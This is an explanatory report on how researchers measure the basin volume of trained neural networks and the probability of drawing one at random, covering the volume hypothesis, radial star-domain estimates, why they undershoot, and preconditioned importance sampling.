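# Measuring the basin volume of a trained neural network and the probability of drawing it at random

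## What is the volume of a basin, and why measure it?

The basin volume of a trained neural network is the amount of weight space around it in which other networks perform about as well. Researchers also express this as the probability that a network with randomly chosen weights would fall in that region. They care about these quantities because of one explanation for why neural networks work on new data, which is that training finds good networks mostly because they take up more of weight space.

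A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Small experimental networks have a few thousand weights, and large language models have many billions. For a fixed architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), each setting of the N weights gives one network, which is a point in an N-dimensional space called weight space. The loss gives each point a height. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to an example's correct label, averaged over the examples. The loss is zero if the network assigns a probability of 100% to every correct label, about 0.105 if it assigns 90%, and about 0.69 if it assigns 50%.

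Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss on the training data. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a few examples at a time to estimate how to change the weights to lower the loss. Test data come from the same source but are not used in training, and a network generalizes if it also does well on them.

It is somewhat puzzling that neural networks generalize at all. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network with 269,722 weights and a linear model with 298,369 on the same 50,000 small images. Both models had far more weights than there were images, and both fitted the training data perfectly. On test images, the network scored 92% and the linear model 49%. Neural networks can also generalize badly. When the researchers rewarded a network for wrong answers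 on extra examples of house numbers, it reached 100% accuracy on the training data but only 28.2% on the test data. The same architecture, trained normally, reached 97.1% on the test data. So weight space contains networks that fit the training data perfectly but generalize very badly, and ordinary training somehow doesn't end at them.

### From a point to a region

A basin's volume measures how much the weights of a trained network, called the anchor, can change before the network gets noticeably worse. The basin is the region around the anchor where the loss stays below a chosen cutoff. Huang and colleagues set the cutoff at a loss of 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 90% on the correct label. The choice of 0.1 is arbitrary. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) uses the same value for images but 0.01 for networks trained on modular arithmetic, where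 typical losses are much smaller.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) mostly uses KL divergence instead of loss to define a basin. KL divergence measures how far one network's output probabilities differ from another's, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero at the anchor by definition and can be computed without correct labels. It is also a stricter test than loss, because a network that reaches the same loss as the anchor by getting different examples right would pass a loss cutoff but could easily fail a KL cutoff.

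The size of the region can mean two things. Ordinary volume, or the uniform measure, counts all parts of weight space equally. The initialization measure weighs each part by the chance of drawing it as the starting point for training. Programmers usually draw the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve centred on zero. Under this measure, the size of a basin is the probability that a random draw lands inside it.

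Two basins can have the same volume but different probabilities, even in a network with a single weight w. If the loss is w² and the cutoff is 0.01, the basin runs from −0.1 to 0.1. Its ordinary volume (here a length) is 0.2, and a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lands in it about 8% of the time. Shifting the basin so that its lowest point is at w = 3 leaves the length at 0.2, but a draw then lands in it only about 0.09% of the time, almost ninety times less often.

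If some weight has no effect on the outputs, the basin extends forever in that direction and its ordinary volume is infinite. Measuring the basin by probability avoids this problem, because a probability is at most 1.

### Two meanings of "basin"

In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which a process reaches a given end state. This can differ from the low-loss region. In the one-weight example, gradient descent with small steps reaches the bottom from anywhere, so the basin of attraction is the entire line, while the low-loss region is 0.2 wide. In this report, "basin" without qualification means the low-loss region.

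Huang and colleagues use both meanings of "basin". They argue that a random search is more likely to land in the "attraction basin" of a good solution than in that of a bad one. But they measure the region with loss below 0.1, a definition they chose because they could compute its volume efficiently. Their argument therefore needs the extra assumption that solutions with larger low-loss regions also have larger attraction basins. This need not be true. If two valleys are separated by a ridge, a ball released at a random spot rolls into the valley on its side of the ridge. Its chance of reaching each valley depends on where the ridge is, not on how wide the valley floor is, so a narrow valley can be the more likely destination.

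In real networks, larger low-loss regions may also be reached from a larger share of starting points, but measuring a region's volume can't establish that by itself. As future work, Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct measurement, which is to estimate the probability of drawing a starting point from which training leads to a given behaviour. This would correspond almost exactly to the probability that SGD produces the behaviour.

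### Why volumes come as logarithms

When a shape in n dimensions grows by the same factor in every direction, its volume grows by that factor to the power n. If two basins in a network with a million weights have the same shape, but one is 1% wider in every direction, the wider basin's volume is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³²¹, times as large. If it were twice as wide in every direction, the factor would be 2ᴺ, where N is the number of weights, as Fan and colleagues note. For a million weights, that number has more than 300,000 digits.

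The standard number format on a computer cannot represent numbers much larger than 10³⁰⁸, so researchers work with the logarithm of the volume and compare basins in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that weights drawn from its initialization distribution would match its behaviour to within 0.01 nats at about one in 10 to the power 360 million. They liken this to correctly picking one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The useful quantity is the gap in log volume between two networks of the same architecture, since a single volume means little in isolation.

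Plots of the loss along two directions show good solutions in somewhat wider valleys than bad ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the chance of hitting a region at random depends on its volume rather than its width, and that in high dimension a modest difference in width becomes an enormous difference in volume.

A 1% error in the measured width of a million-weight basin changes its computed volume by the same 4,321 orders of magnitude. Unless a similar error in the other basin cancels it, the comparison will be wrong by that amount. A measured gap of several thousand orders of magnitude could therefore be the result of a small error in width.

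### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is the claim that training yields networks that generalize mainly because such networks fill more of the low-loss part of weight space. Many weight settings fit the training data, but only some of them generalize. If those that generalize take up nearly all the low-loss volume, almost any procedure that lowers the loss will end at one of them, provided the procedure has no strong bias of its own. The more common explanation is that SGD has an implicit bias, meaning that the way it moves through weight space steers it toward solutions that generalize. Under the volume hypothesis, generalization is due mostly to the architecture, which determines how much volume each kind of network fills.

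Researchers have used the name "volume hypothesis" for two different claims. The first is that the low-loss region, or basin, around a network that generalizes is larger than the one around a network that fits only the training data. The second is that most of the weight settings that fit the training data generalize. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) make this distinction in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They define the hypothesis as the second claim, and note that Scherlis and Belrose, like Fan and colleagues, focus on the volume of low-loss basins instead.

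Neither claim implies the other, because basins can differ in number as well as in size. Suppose a bad network sits in a single basin with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and good networks sit in 10²⁰⁰ basins with probability 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰ each. Every good basin is a hundred orders of magnitude smaller than the bad one. Together, though, the good basins have probability 10⁻⁹⁰⁰, a hundred orders of magnitude more than the bad one, so a random draw that fits the data is almost certain to be good. The claim about shares is true here even though the claim about basin size is false. Fan and colleagues allow for this case when they note that the volumes of individual minima can be small as long as there are many of them.

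The two claims also call for different experiments. To test the claim about basin size, a researcher would pick some anchors and measure outward from each. The claim about shares is harder to test, because a handful of anchors can't reveal what the rest of weight space contains. The researcher would have to draw weights at random or find a cleverer way to count. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis that networks should still generalize if gradient descent is replaced with drawing weights at random until some setting fits the training data. The paper describes whether this holds for wide and deep networks as an open question. Either claim helps explain training only if SGD ends up in different regions roughly in proportion to their volume, and measuring the regions alone can't show that it does.

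Pakman and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that "solutions that generalize take up a lot of room" is either tautological or ill-defined as a foundation for a theory, because whether a network generalizes depends on the data used to test it. They would rather start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Good solutions then have large volumes whenever the true pattern in the data is simple. Pakman and colleagues seem right to explain large volumes by simplicity bias. But their objection is weaker against measuring volume, since the room a given kind of network takes up is well defined once one has fixed the test and the distribution of the weights.

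### Where the idea came from

The link between volume in weight space and generalization is much older than the hypothesis. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays approximately constant. They argue that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe than a sharp one because its weights can be specified less precisely. If a weight lies in an interval of length 1 and any value in a stretch of length 1/8 is good enough, it takes three halvings of the interval, or three bits, to locate the weight. If the stretch is twice as long, two bits are enough. According to the minimum description length principle, models with shorter descriptions tend to generalize better, so flat minima should too.

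Many of the terms used today have counterparts in that work. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber set a "tolerable error", which serves as a cutoff. They place a box around each acceptable network, with edges parallel to the weight axes. The negative logarithm of the box's volume is, up to a constant, the number of bits needed to describe the weights. In their earlier *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, the box ends where the training error exceeds the tolerance, while in the 1997 version it ends where the network's outputs change by more than a small amount. These two limits closely resemble the modern loss cutoff and KL cutoff. Their aim was practical, and they added a penalty that pushes training towards large boxes.

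Huang and colleagues asked why ordinary training ends in flat regions even without such a penalty. They answered with the volume argument, and supported it by reporting that basins around good networks were more than 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, then searched without gradients and found that networks obtained by random guessing could match those trained with SGD on small training sets. They also introduced the term "volume hypothesis".

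### Why it matters which network training finds

Basin volume also matters to people who worry about what advanced AI systems will end up pursuing. Several different objectives can fit the same training data but lead to different behaviour in situations that the data didn't cover. If training tends to end in large basins, volume might predict which of those objectives a network learns. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes flat basins as that community's standard explanation of generalization, but disputes that they are the whole story. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates can eventually help to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), scheming and other hidden, unwanted behaviour, but their experiments don't test this.

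## How is a basin's size estimated, and which region does the estimate cover?

Researchers usually estimate a basin's volume by measuring how far they can move from the anchor in random directions before the loss reaches the cutoff. These distances determine a volume, much as a circle's radius determines its area. But the volume covers only the points that a straight line from the anchor can reach without leaving the low-loss region, which may be a small part of that region.

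### From distances to a volume

One way to find the area of a two-dimensional region is to cut it into thin wedges that meet at a central point. Let r(u) be the distance from that point to the edge in the direction u. A full circle of radius r has an area of πr², so a wedge in the direction u that spans a thousandth of a full turn has an area of about πr(u)²/1000. Adding up the wedges gives π times the average of r(u)² over all directions.

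The same argument works in n dimensions, with narrow cones instead of wedges. A ball of radius r has volume ωₙrⁿ, where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. This is π in two dimensions, 4π/3 in three, and π^(n/2)/Γ(1 + n/2) in general, where the gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions. So the volume of the region is

V = ωₙ × (the average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions u).

Huang and colleagues use this formula and estimate the average from 3,000 random directions.

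An ellipse with half-axes of 1 and 4 shows how the formula behaves. At an angle θ from the short axis, r² = 16/(1 + 15cos²θ). The average of this over all angles is exactly 4, so the area is 4π, or about 12.57, which agrees with the usual formula for an ellipse. Now suppose that a researcher samples only four directions:

| Angle from the short axis | r | r² |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 30° | 1.14 | 1.31 |
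| 50° | 1.49 | 2.22 |
| 70° | 2.41 | 5.81 |

The r² values average 2.59, so the estimated area is 8.1, about a third too small. If the last direction had been at 85° instead of 70°, its r² would have been 14.4 and the estimated area 14.9, which is too large. The estimate depends heavily on whether a direction falls near the long axis. Only about 30% of directions have an r² above the average over all directions.

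This gets much worse when the power is the number of weights instead of 2. Scherlis and Belrose test their method on a small network with 4,810 weights, where a direction whose radius is 1% longer than another's contributes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much to the average. The longest radius in the sample therefore determines almost the whole estimate, which usually comes out too small.

### The procedure and its cost

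The algorithm has five steps.

1. Draw a number from a Gaussian distribution for each weight, then divide the list of numbers by its length. This gives a direction, and all directions are equally likely.
2. Find a distance in that direction at which the loss (or KL divergence) is above the cutoff. Test the point halfway between the anchor and that distance, keep the half of the interval that contains the crossing, and repeat. This is a binary search.
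3. Multiply the logarithm of the distance by n. The result is the logarithm of rⁿ.
4. Repeat for k directions. Subtract the largest of the k logarithms from all of them, undo the logarithms, take the average, then take the logarithm again and add the largest one back.
5. Add the logarithm of ωₙ.

The fourth step gives the logarithm of the average, which is different from the average of the logarithms. For the ellipse, averaging the logarithms of r² over all directions and then exponentiating would give 2.56 instead of 4. The fifth step doesn't affect comparisons between two networks with the same architecture, since ωₙ is the same for both.

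Each step of the binary search halves the possible error in the radius. In a network with a million weights, an error of about two parts in a million in the radius changes the volume by a factor of ten, so it takes around twenty steps to bring the error below that level. More steps don't help with the larger problem, which is that the estimate depends on which directions are sampled.

Most of the computation goes into the tests in the second step. Each test is a forward pass, which runs the network on every example in a dataset and computes the loss, without gradients. Fan and colleagues use 500 directions and 100 forward passes per direction, or 50,000 passes over the dataset for each volume. They found the same trends with only 50 directions. Scherlis and Belrose mostly use 100 directions and small datasets, such as 1,024 images for a classifier with 3.4 million weights. With twenty halvings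 per direction, that would take about two million image evaluations, the same number as forty passes over the classifier's training set of 50,000 images. This is little enough computation to repeat the estimate at many points during training.

### Why the result is a star domain

Huang and colleagues restrict the basin to points "in a neighborhood of the minimizer", without saying where the neighbourhood ends. Scherlis and Belrose show that the method determines the boundary, because it measures the largest star domain around the anchor that stays below the cutoff. In a star domain, the straight line from the anchor to any point in it stays inside the domain. If a line from the anchor leaves the low-loss region and re-enters it further out, the second stretch doesn't count.

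Strictly speaking, this requires the search to find the first crossing on each line. A binary search can miss a narrow ridge if its test points fall on either side of it, and would then include the ridge and whatever lies behind it in the estimate. Testing points in order from the anchor outwards makes such a miss less likely, but takes more forward passes.

A network with only two weights shows the difference between a basin and its star domain. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so only the product w₁w₂ affects its output. Suppose the correct product is 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)² and the cutoff is 0.04. The low-loss region then contains every point whose product is between 0.8 and 1.2. Where both weights are positive, this region is a curved valley that keeps narrowing but never ends, and its area is infinite.

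Fan and colleagues derived a formula for the star domain in this example. With the anchor at w₁ = w₂ = 1, the formula gives an area of about 0.68, and the star domain extends from w₁ = 0.30 to w₁ = 2.67. The point (4, 0.25) is outside it, even though a network with those weights computes the same function as the anchor. Halfway between the anchor and that point, at (2.5, 0.625), the product of the weights is 1.56 and the loss is 0.32, eight times the cutoff.

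### Boxes, ellipsoids and convex bodies

The star domain is one of several shapes that could approximate a basin. The others require stronger assumptions, but some have simple volume formulas.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box is the simplest region. Its edges are parallel to the weight axes, so its volume is the product of the edge lengths, and no random directions are needed. But a box lets each weight vary independently of the others. In the two-weight valley, increasing w₁ does little harm if w₂ decreases to compensate, but a box must also include the corner where both weights increase. The largest box centred on the anchor therefore has an area of 0.036, about a nineteenth of the star domain's. In a large network, many weights can compensate for one another, and a box excludes the extra volume this allows.

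An ellipsoid can tilt to follow a direction that isn't aligned with the parameter axes. Its shape comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves around the anchor. If the anchor is at a minimum and the loss is exactly quadratic, the region where the loss has risen by less than c is an ellipsoid. Its half-axes have lengths √(2c/λ), where λ ranges over the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Its volume is the product of these lengths times ωₙ, the volume of the n-dimensional unit ball. This formula gives the exact volume of such a basin without any sampling.

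However, the Hessian describes the loss only very close to the anchor. In the two-weight example, its eigenvalues at the anchor are 4 and 0. The zero makes the half-axis along the valley infinite, so the ellipsoid becomes an endless straight strip. But the loss along that straight line grows with the fourth power of the distance and reaches the cutoff at a distance of 0.63. If training stops short of a minimum, an eigenvalue can also be negative, and then there is no ellipsoid. The matrix also has n² entries, which is more than ten trillion for the classifier with 3.4 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose use a full Hessian only for very small networks, and only to improve the choice of random directions.

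The third alternative is to assume that the basin is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan (1991) showed that random walks can estimate the volume of a convex body in a number of steps that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of dimensions. The algorithm starts with a small ball of known volume inside the body and enlarges it in stages until it contains the whole body. At each stage, a random walk through the part of the body inside the larger ball estimates the fraction of that part that also lies in the smaller ball. Dividing the first ball's volume by the product of these fractions gives the volume of the body. If each ball has at most twice the volume of the one before, every fraction is at least a half, which is large enough for the walk to estimate accurately.

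This method guarantees accuracy, which the radial method doesn't. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volume. But the guarantee depends on convexity, because a convex body has no narrow passages where a random walk could get stuck. Even for convex bodies, the number of steps in a later version by Lovász and Vempala grows roughly as n⁴, where n is the number of weights. For a million weights, that is about 10²⁴ steps.

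Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption. In the two-weight valley, the points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product of the weights is about 1.56 instead of 1, so the loss is above zero. The anchor's star domain contains both points without containing the midpoint, which is impossible for a convex body.

Experiments with random walks suggest that samplers can get stuck in some networks. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues, 2025) used a random walk guided by gradients to explore the low-loss regions of small networks with one hidden layer and random labels. When the networks had barely enough weights to fit the data, the low-loss region had a spiky shape, and the spikes could trap general sampling methods. With many more weights than necessary, the region became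 flat and easy to sample, although a flat region can still bend. This second case is more relevant to the volume hypothesis, which is about networks with more weights than they need.

### Are low-loss regions star-shaped?

Every anchor has a star domain, so the radial method always gives an estimate, but the estimate's usefulness depends on how much of the low-loss region the star domain covers. Most research has examined the slightly different question of whether straight lines from at least one point reach all the solutions, meaning all the weight settings that fit the training data.

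In one very simple model, some solutions seem to be connected to almost all others by direct paths that stay within the set of solutions. Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, studied a single artificial neuron whose weights lie on a sphere. A solution is a choice of weights that satisfies a set of random constraints, each requiring the neuron's output for some input to stay above a negative threshold. Using a method from statistical physics, they analysed the shortest path on the sphere between two solutions. With a threshold of −0.5 and as many constraints as weights, the path between two typical solutions violates some constraints. But a minority of solutions keep all outputs above about −0.17, and the paths from these to almost every other solution violate none. In numerical experiments with more constraints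 per weight, this no longer held.

So even when a set of solutions is star-shaped, the measured volume depends on the anchor. The star domain around one of the special solutions would cover nearly the whole set, while the one around a typical solution would leave out most of the other typical solutions. Trained networks may be better anchors than typical solutions. When Annesi and colleagues trained the neuron with SGD on the usual classification loss, separate runs ended at solutions with clear paths between them.

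Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, proved a related result for two-layer networks, where a "student" network learns to imitate a smaller "teacher" network. At any perfect solution, each student neuron either copies the direction of one teacher neuron or is zero. A straight line of perfect solutions joins two student networks only if no student neuron copies different teacher neurons in the two. Two wide networks drawn at random are very unlikely to meet this condition. But a third network can serve as a centre, joined to both by straight lines of perfect solutions, if it uses only the neurons that copy the same teacher neuron in both and sets the rest to zero.

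A centre for k solutions needs neurons that have the same role in all k, and these become rare as k grows. Lin and colleagues' proof needs a width that increases in proportion to Mᵏ, where M is the number of teacher neurons. With four teacher neurons, Mᵏ is 16 for two solutions but over a million for ten. The theorem therefore covers a limited number of solutions at once and doesn't prove that the whole region is star-shaped.

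The most direct evidence from realistic networks comes from Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*. They conjecture that the solutions SGD can reach form a star domain, provided one may first reorder each network's hidden units. To look for a centre, they trained a "star model" to have low loss along the straight lines between itself and up to 50 ordinary trained networks. They then measured the barrier along lines from the star model to other networks not used in its training. The barrier is the largest rise in loss above what the two ends of the line would suggest.

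For the image classifier ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the average barrier was 0.078 from the star model and 0.383 between two ordinary networks. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the barriers were 0.756 and 2.905, and on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, they were 2.794 and 5.948. Barriers from the star model were lower in all eight combinations of network, dataset and training method, but only the first, at 0.078, would count as connected under the cutoff of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues use. Wider networks have lower barriers, and in the widest that Sonthalia and colleagues tested, the barriers were around 0.004 and 0.012.

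Sonthalia and colleagues note that their conjecture is unproven and that many of the barriers are well above zero, though they expect better search methods to lower them. The barriers kept falling as they used more networks to train the star model. But volume measurements start from ordinary trained networks, and they conclude that most solutions aren't star points and have no low-loss lines to other solutions. The star domain around an ordinary anchor therefore probably contains only a small part of the solutions that training could have found.

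### What one star domain leaves out

The estimate omits some low-loss regions, including parts of curved valleys. Earlier research found that a simple low-loss curve connects almost any two trained networks, even when the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. Such a curve leaves the anchor's star domain at some point, and the estimate doesn't count the part outside it.

Scherlis and Belrose expect this to affect KL regions less than loss regions, because a KL cutoff is stricter. That is plausible, but a stricter cutoff can only help in parts of a valley where the network's behaviour changes. In the two-weight example, the function is identical all along the middle of the valley, so a KL cutoff leaves the valley as long and as curved as before.

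The estimate also omits separate basins. The two-weight network has a second valley where both weights are negative, since (−1) × (−1) is also 1. A straight line from the anchor to that valley crosses a point where the product of the weights is zero and the loss is 1, so the estimate includes none of the second valley.

In larger networks, many of the separate basins are copies of one another. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing the function it computes. A layer of 256 units can be ordered in 256! ways, or about 10⁵⁰⁷. The network that Fan and colleagues use for handwritten digits has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, which gives about 3 × 10⁷²² copies. Each copy has a basin of the same size, and the star domain around the anchor normally lies in only one of these basins.

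The copies affect the probability of drawing a network that behaves like the anchor, since a random draw could land near any of them. They have almost no effect on a comparison between two networks with the same architecture, because both have the same number of copies as long as no two hidden units are identical. Basins that aren't copies of each other are a more serious problem, since one kind of network may have far more of them than another.

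Fan and colleagues argue that leaving out part of the low-loss region also has an advantage. The full region may be infinite, and networks in different parts of it can perform very differently on test data. In grokking, for example, a network fits its training data early and learns to generalize only much later, while its training loss stays low. A single volume for the entire region would include the network both before and after it learned to generalize. A local volume covers only networks close to the anchor, though their performance on test data may also vary.

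## Why does the simple estimate come out too small, and can it be corrected?

The simple estimate comes out too small because most of a basin's volume lies in rare, long directions that random sampling almost never finds. Even within the star domain, the estimate usually misses nearly all of the volume. For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose put the shortfall at millions of orders of magnitude. Oversampling the flatter directions recovers some of the missing volume, but it doesn't show how much is still missing.

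The estimate is usually too small, but it is right on average. Suppose a method returns 1 in all but one of every million runs, and 10¹² in the remaining run. Its average is about a million. If the true answer is also a million, the method is statistically unbiased, yet almost every run gives an answer a million times too small.

### An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions

An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with 500 half-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10 has 10⁵⁰⁰ times the volume of the unit ball, since that ratio is the product of the half-axes.

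Suppose a researcher measures the ellipsoid's radius from its centre in random directions. Let s be the share of a direction's squared length that lies along the long axes. The radius in that direction is r = 1/√(1 − 0.99s). A random direction spreads its squared length almost evenly over all 1,000 axes, so s is close to 0.5 and r is about 1.41. The 1,000th power of this radius is about 10¹⁴⁸, so the volume estimated from a typical direction is 352 orders of magnitude too small.

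Most of the volume lies in directions with s near 0.99, where the radius is about 7.1. Only about one random direction in 10³⁵² is of this kind, so no feasible sample will include one. The 1,000th power of 7.1 is about 10⁸⁵², and multiplying it by the fraction of such directions, about 10⁻³⁵², gives the correct 10⁵⁰⁰.

Using more directions helps very little. The estimate is roughly 10¹⁷² with 100 directions and roughly 10¹⁹⁴ with a million, so 10,000 times as much work recovers only 22 of the missing orders of magnitude.

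The true volume and the typical radius depend on two different averages of the half-axes. A ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid has a radius equal to the geometric mean of the half-axes, which is √(1 × 10), or 3.16. The typical radius is the square root of the harmonic mean of the squared half-axes. The squared half-axes are 1 and 100 in equal numbers, so their harmonic mean is 1.98 and the typical radius is 1.41. Scherlis and Belrose also compare these two means in an appendix.

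Short axes affect a harmonic mean much more than long ones do. If the long half-axes grew from 10 to 1,000, the ellipsoid's volume would increase by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but the typical radius would only rise from 1.407 to 1.414. The radius measured in a random direction therefore barely depends on how long the long axes are.

### Why repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the error

The logarithm of an unbiased volume estimate is too low on average. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms of some numbers is never more than the logarithm of their average, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. If the logarithm of the estimate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gap is σ²/2, so it grows quickly as the estimates spread out.

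Averaging over many directions doesn't remove the gap, because the longest radius contributes almost all of the average. If r_max is the longest of k sampled radii, the average of rⁿ lies between r_maxⁿ/k and r_maxⁿ. For 1,000 directions, these limits are only three orders of magnitude apart. An extra direction therefore changes the estimate substantially only if its radius is longer than all the previous ones.

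The estimates can also be close together and all be wrong. In the 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid, the estimates from single directions have a standard deviation of only 9.5 orders of magnitude, but they are about 352 orders too low. The rule for a normal distribution predicts a gap of only 104 orders. It fails here because the volume comes from directions so rare that the normal approximation doesn't describe them.

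### How widely the samples spread

The spread of the samples depends on the shape of the region. Scherlis and Belrose derive a formula for this spread in an appendix, but the formula seems to contain an error.

For an ellipsoid with half-axes aᵢ, let λᵢ = 1/aᵢ², so that steep directions have large values of λ. If the basin is quadratic, these values are proportional to the eigenvalues of the Hessian. In a direction u with components uᵢ, let q be the sum of λᵢuᵢ². The radius is then 1/√q, and

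ln rⁿ = −(n/2) ln q.

Over all directions, the mean of q equals the mean of the λᵢ, and the variance of q is 2/(n + 2) times the variance of the λᵢ. The delta method approximates the variance of ln q by the variance of q divided by the square of its mean. Multiplying by (n/2)² gives

variance of ln rⁿ ≈ (n²/4) × 2/(n + 2) × CV² = n²/(2(n + 2)) × CV²,

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the λᵢ divided by their mean. The paper prints n³ where this derivation gives n².

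The two formulas can be checked on the ellipsoid, where half the λ values are 1 and half are 0.01, so CV² is 0.961. The formula with n² gives a standard deviation of 21.9 in natural logarithms, or 9.5 orders of magnitude, while the formula with n³ gives 300 orders of magnitude. A direct calculation supports the smaller figure. The share s has a standard deviation of 0.022, and moving s by that amount from 0.5 changes the estimate by between 9 and 10 orders of magnitude.

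For large n, the standard deviation is therefore about CV × √(n/2). If CV stays the same as networks get larger, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of weights. Scherlis and Belrose write that it is of order n in their case, citing the formula and their experiments. The corrected formula gives this result only if CV² grows in proportion to n, which happens when a fixed number of steep directions account for most of the sum of the λᵢ as n grows.

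The delta method is inaccurate for such spectra because q no longer stays close to its mean, but a direct calculation also gives a spread of order n. If m equally steep directions dominate, the standard deviation of ln rⁿ is about n/√(2m). For a million weights, this is about 100,000 orders of magnitude with ten dominant directions, compared with about 307 when the CV is 1.

The difference comes from how much the share of a random direction's squared length that falls on the steep axes varies between draws. It varies greatly when there are ten steep axes and hardly at all when there are half a million.

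The experiments may still support a spread of order n, since the samples for the networks Scherlis and Belrose measured vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. If the spread is that large, it is probably because a few steep directions dominate. Ordinary variation among the eigenvalues would not be enough to produce it.

### Sampling the flatter directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the shortfall with importance sampling, which means drawing the important cases more often than they naturally occur and then giving each a smaller weight to compensate. They use a preconditioner, a matrix P that stretches random directions towards the flatter ones. The procedure for one sample has four steps:

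1. Draw a direction u with all directions equally likely, as before.
2. Compute v = Pu, which is usually closer to a flat direction than u is.
3. Measure the radius r from the anchor in the direction of v.
4. Use (r/|v|)ⁿ in place of rⁿ, where |v| is the length of v.

Averaging over samples and multiplying by the volume of the unit ball then gives the estimate. The eigenvalues of P must all be positive, and their product, the determinant, must be 1.

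This works because P is a change of coordinates. Applying the inverse of P to every point in the star domain squeezes its long directions and stretches its short ones. The new region has the same volume as the old one because the determinant is 1. Its radius in the direction u is r/|v|, so the procedure is the simple estimate applied to a rounder region. Without the condition on the determinant, the estimate would depend on the arbitrary scale of P, since doubling every entry of P would divide the estimate by 2ⁿ.

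For an ellipsoid, the right preconditioner P makes the estimate exact. In the 1,000-dimensional example, P should multiply lengths along each axis in proportion to its half-axis. Dividing the half-axes 1 and 10 by their geometric mean gives factors of 0.316 and 3.16, which make the determinant 1. P then turns a typical random unit vector into a vector of length 2.25 that points mostly along the long axes, where the radius is 7.1. The ratio of the radius to the vector's length is 3.16, and its 1,000th power is 10⁵⁰⁰. Every other direction gives the same ratio, so a single sample is enough.

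A less accurate preconditioner can help a lot or not at all:

| Assumed ratio of long to short half-axes | Volume suggested by a typical direction, in unit balls |
|---|---|
| 1 (no preconditioner) | 10¹⁴⁸ |
| 3.16 | 10³⁸⁰ |
| 10 (correct) | 10⁵⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 10¹⁴⁸ |

Stretching too far can do as much harm as not stretching at all. With an assumed ratio of 100, the long axes become the short ones, and the transformed ellipsoid is as elongated as the original.

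For a real network, the half-axes are unknown. If the loss or KL divergence is quadratic around the anchor, the Hessian determines their proportions, and the best P is proportional to the Hessian's inverse square root. Scherlis and Belrose take the square root of each eigenvalue's absolute value, add a small number ε, and invert the result. The absolute value handles negative eigenvalues, and ε limits how far P stretches almost flat directions. A larger ε makes the correction weaker.

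Since a full Hessian is far too large for most networks, they also try its diagonal, which has one entry per weight. HesScale, an existing method, approximates this diagonal with little computation. Another substitute comes from Adam, a popular optimizer that keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient during training, called the second moment. The loss tends to be most sensitive to weights with large squared gradients, so the second moments can stand in for the diagonal. If Adam trained the network, they require no extra computation.

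### How well the preconditioners work

Scherlis and Belrose compared the preconditioners on the network with 4,810 weights, which classifies handwritten digits. They measured the KL divergence on 773 images kept out of training, set the cutoff at 0.01 nats and used 3,000 directions. For each method, they chose the ε that gave the largest estimate.

Preconditioning with the Hessian diagonal, HesScale or Adam's second moments produced much larger estimates than using no preconditioner, and the three gave very similar results. Adam's first moments helped somewhat less. Surprisingly, the full Hessian made almost no difference, although in theory it has the most information about the shape of the basin.

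Scherlis and Belrose suggest this may be a kind of overfitting, in which the directions that look flattest at the anchor are slightly misaligned with those that extend furthest. They don't know why restricting the preconditioner to the weight axes helps so much.

Overstretching could be part of the explanation. As in the two-weight valley, the Hessian can make a direction look almost endless when the loss rises a little further out. A full Hessian separates out the flattest combinations of weights and stretches them the most, while each diagonal entry mixes steep and flat combinations and so gives a milder correction. The best ε was 0.1 for the full Hessian and only 0.01 for the diagonal, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The experiment also covers only one small network.

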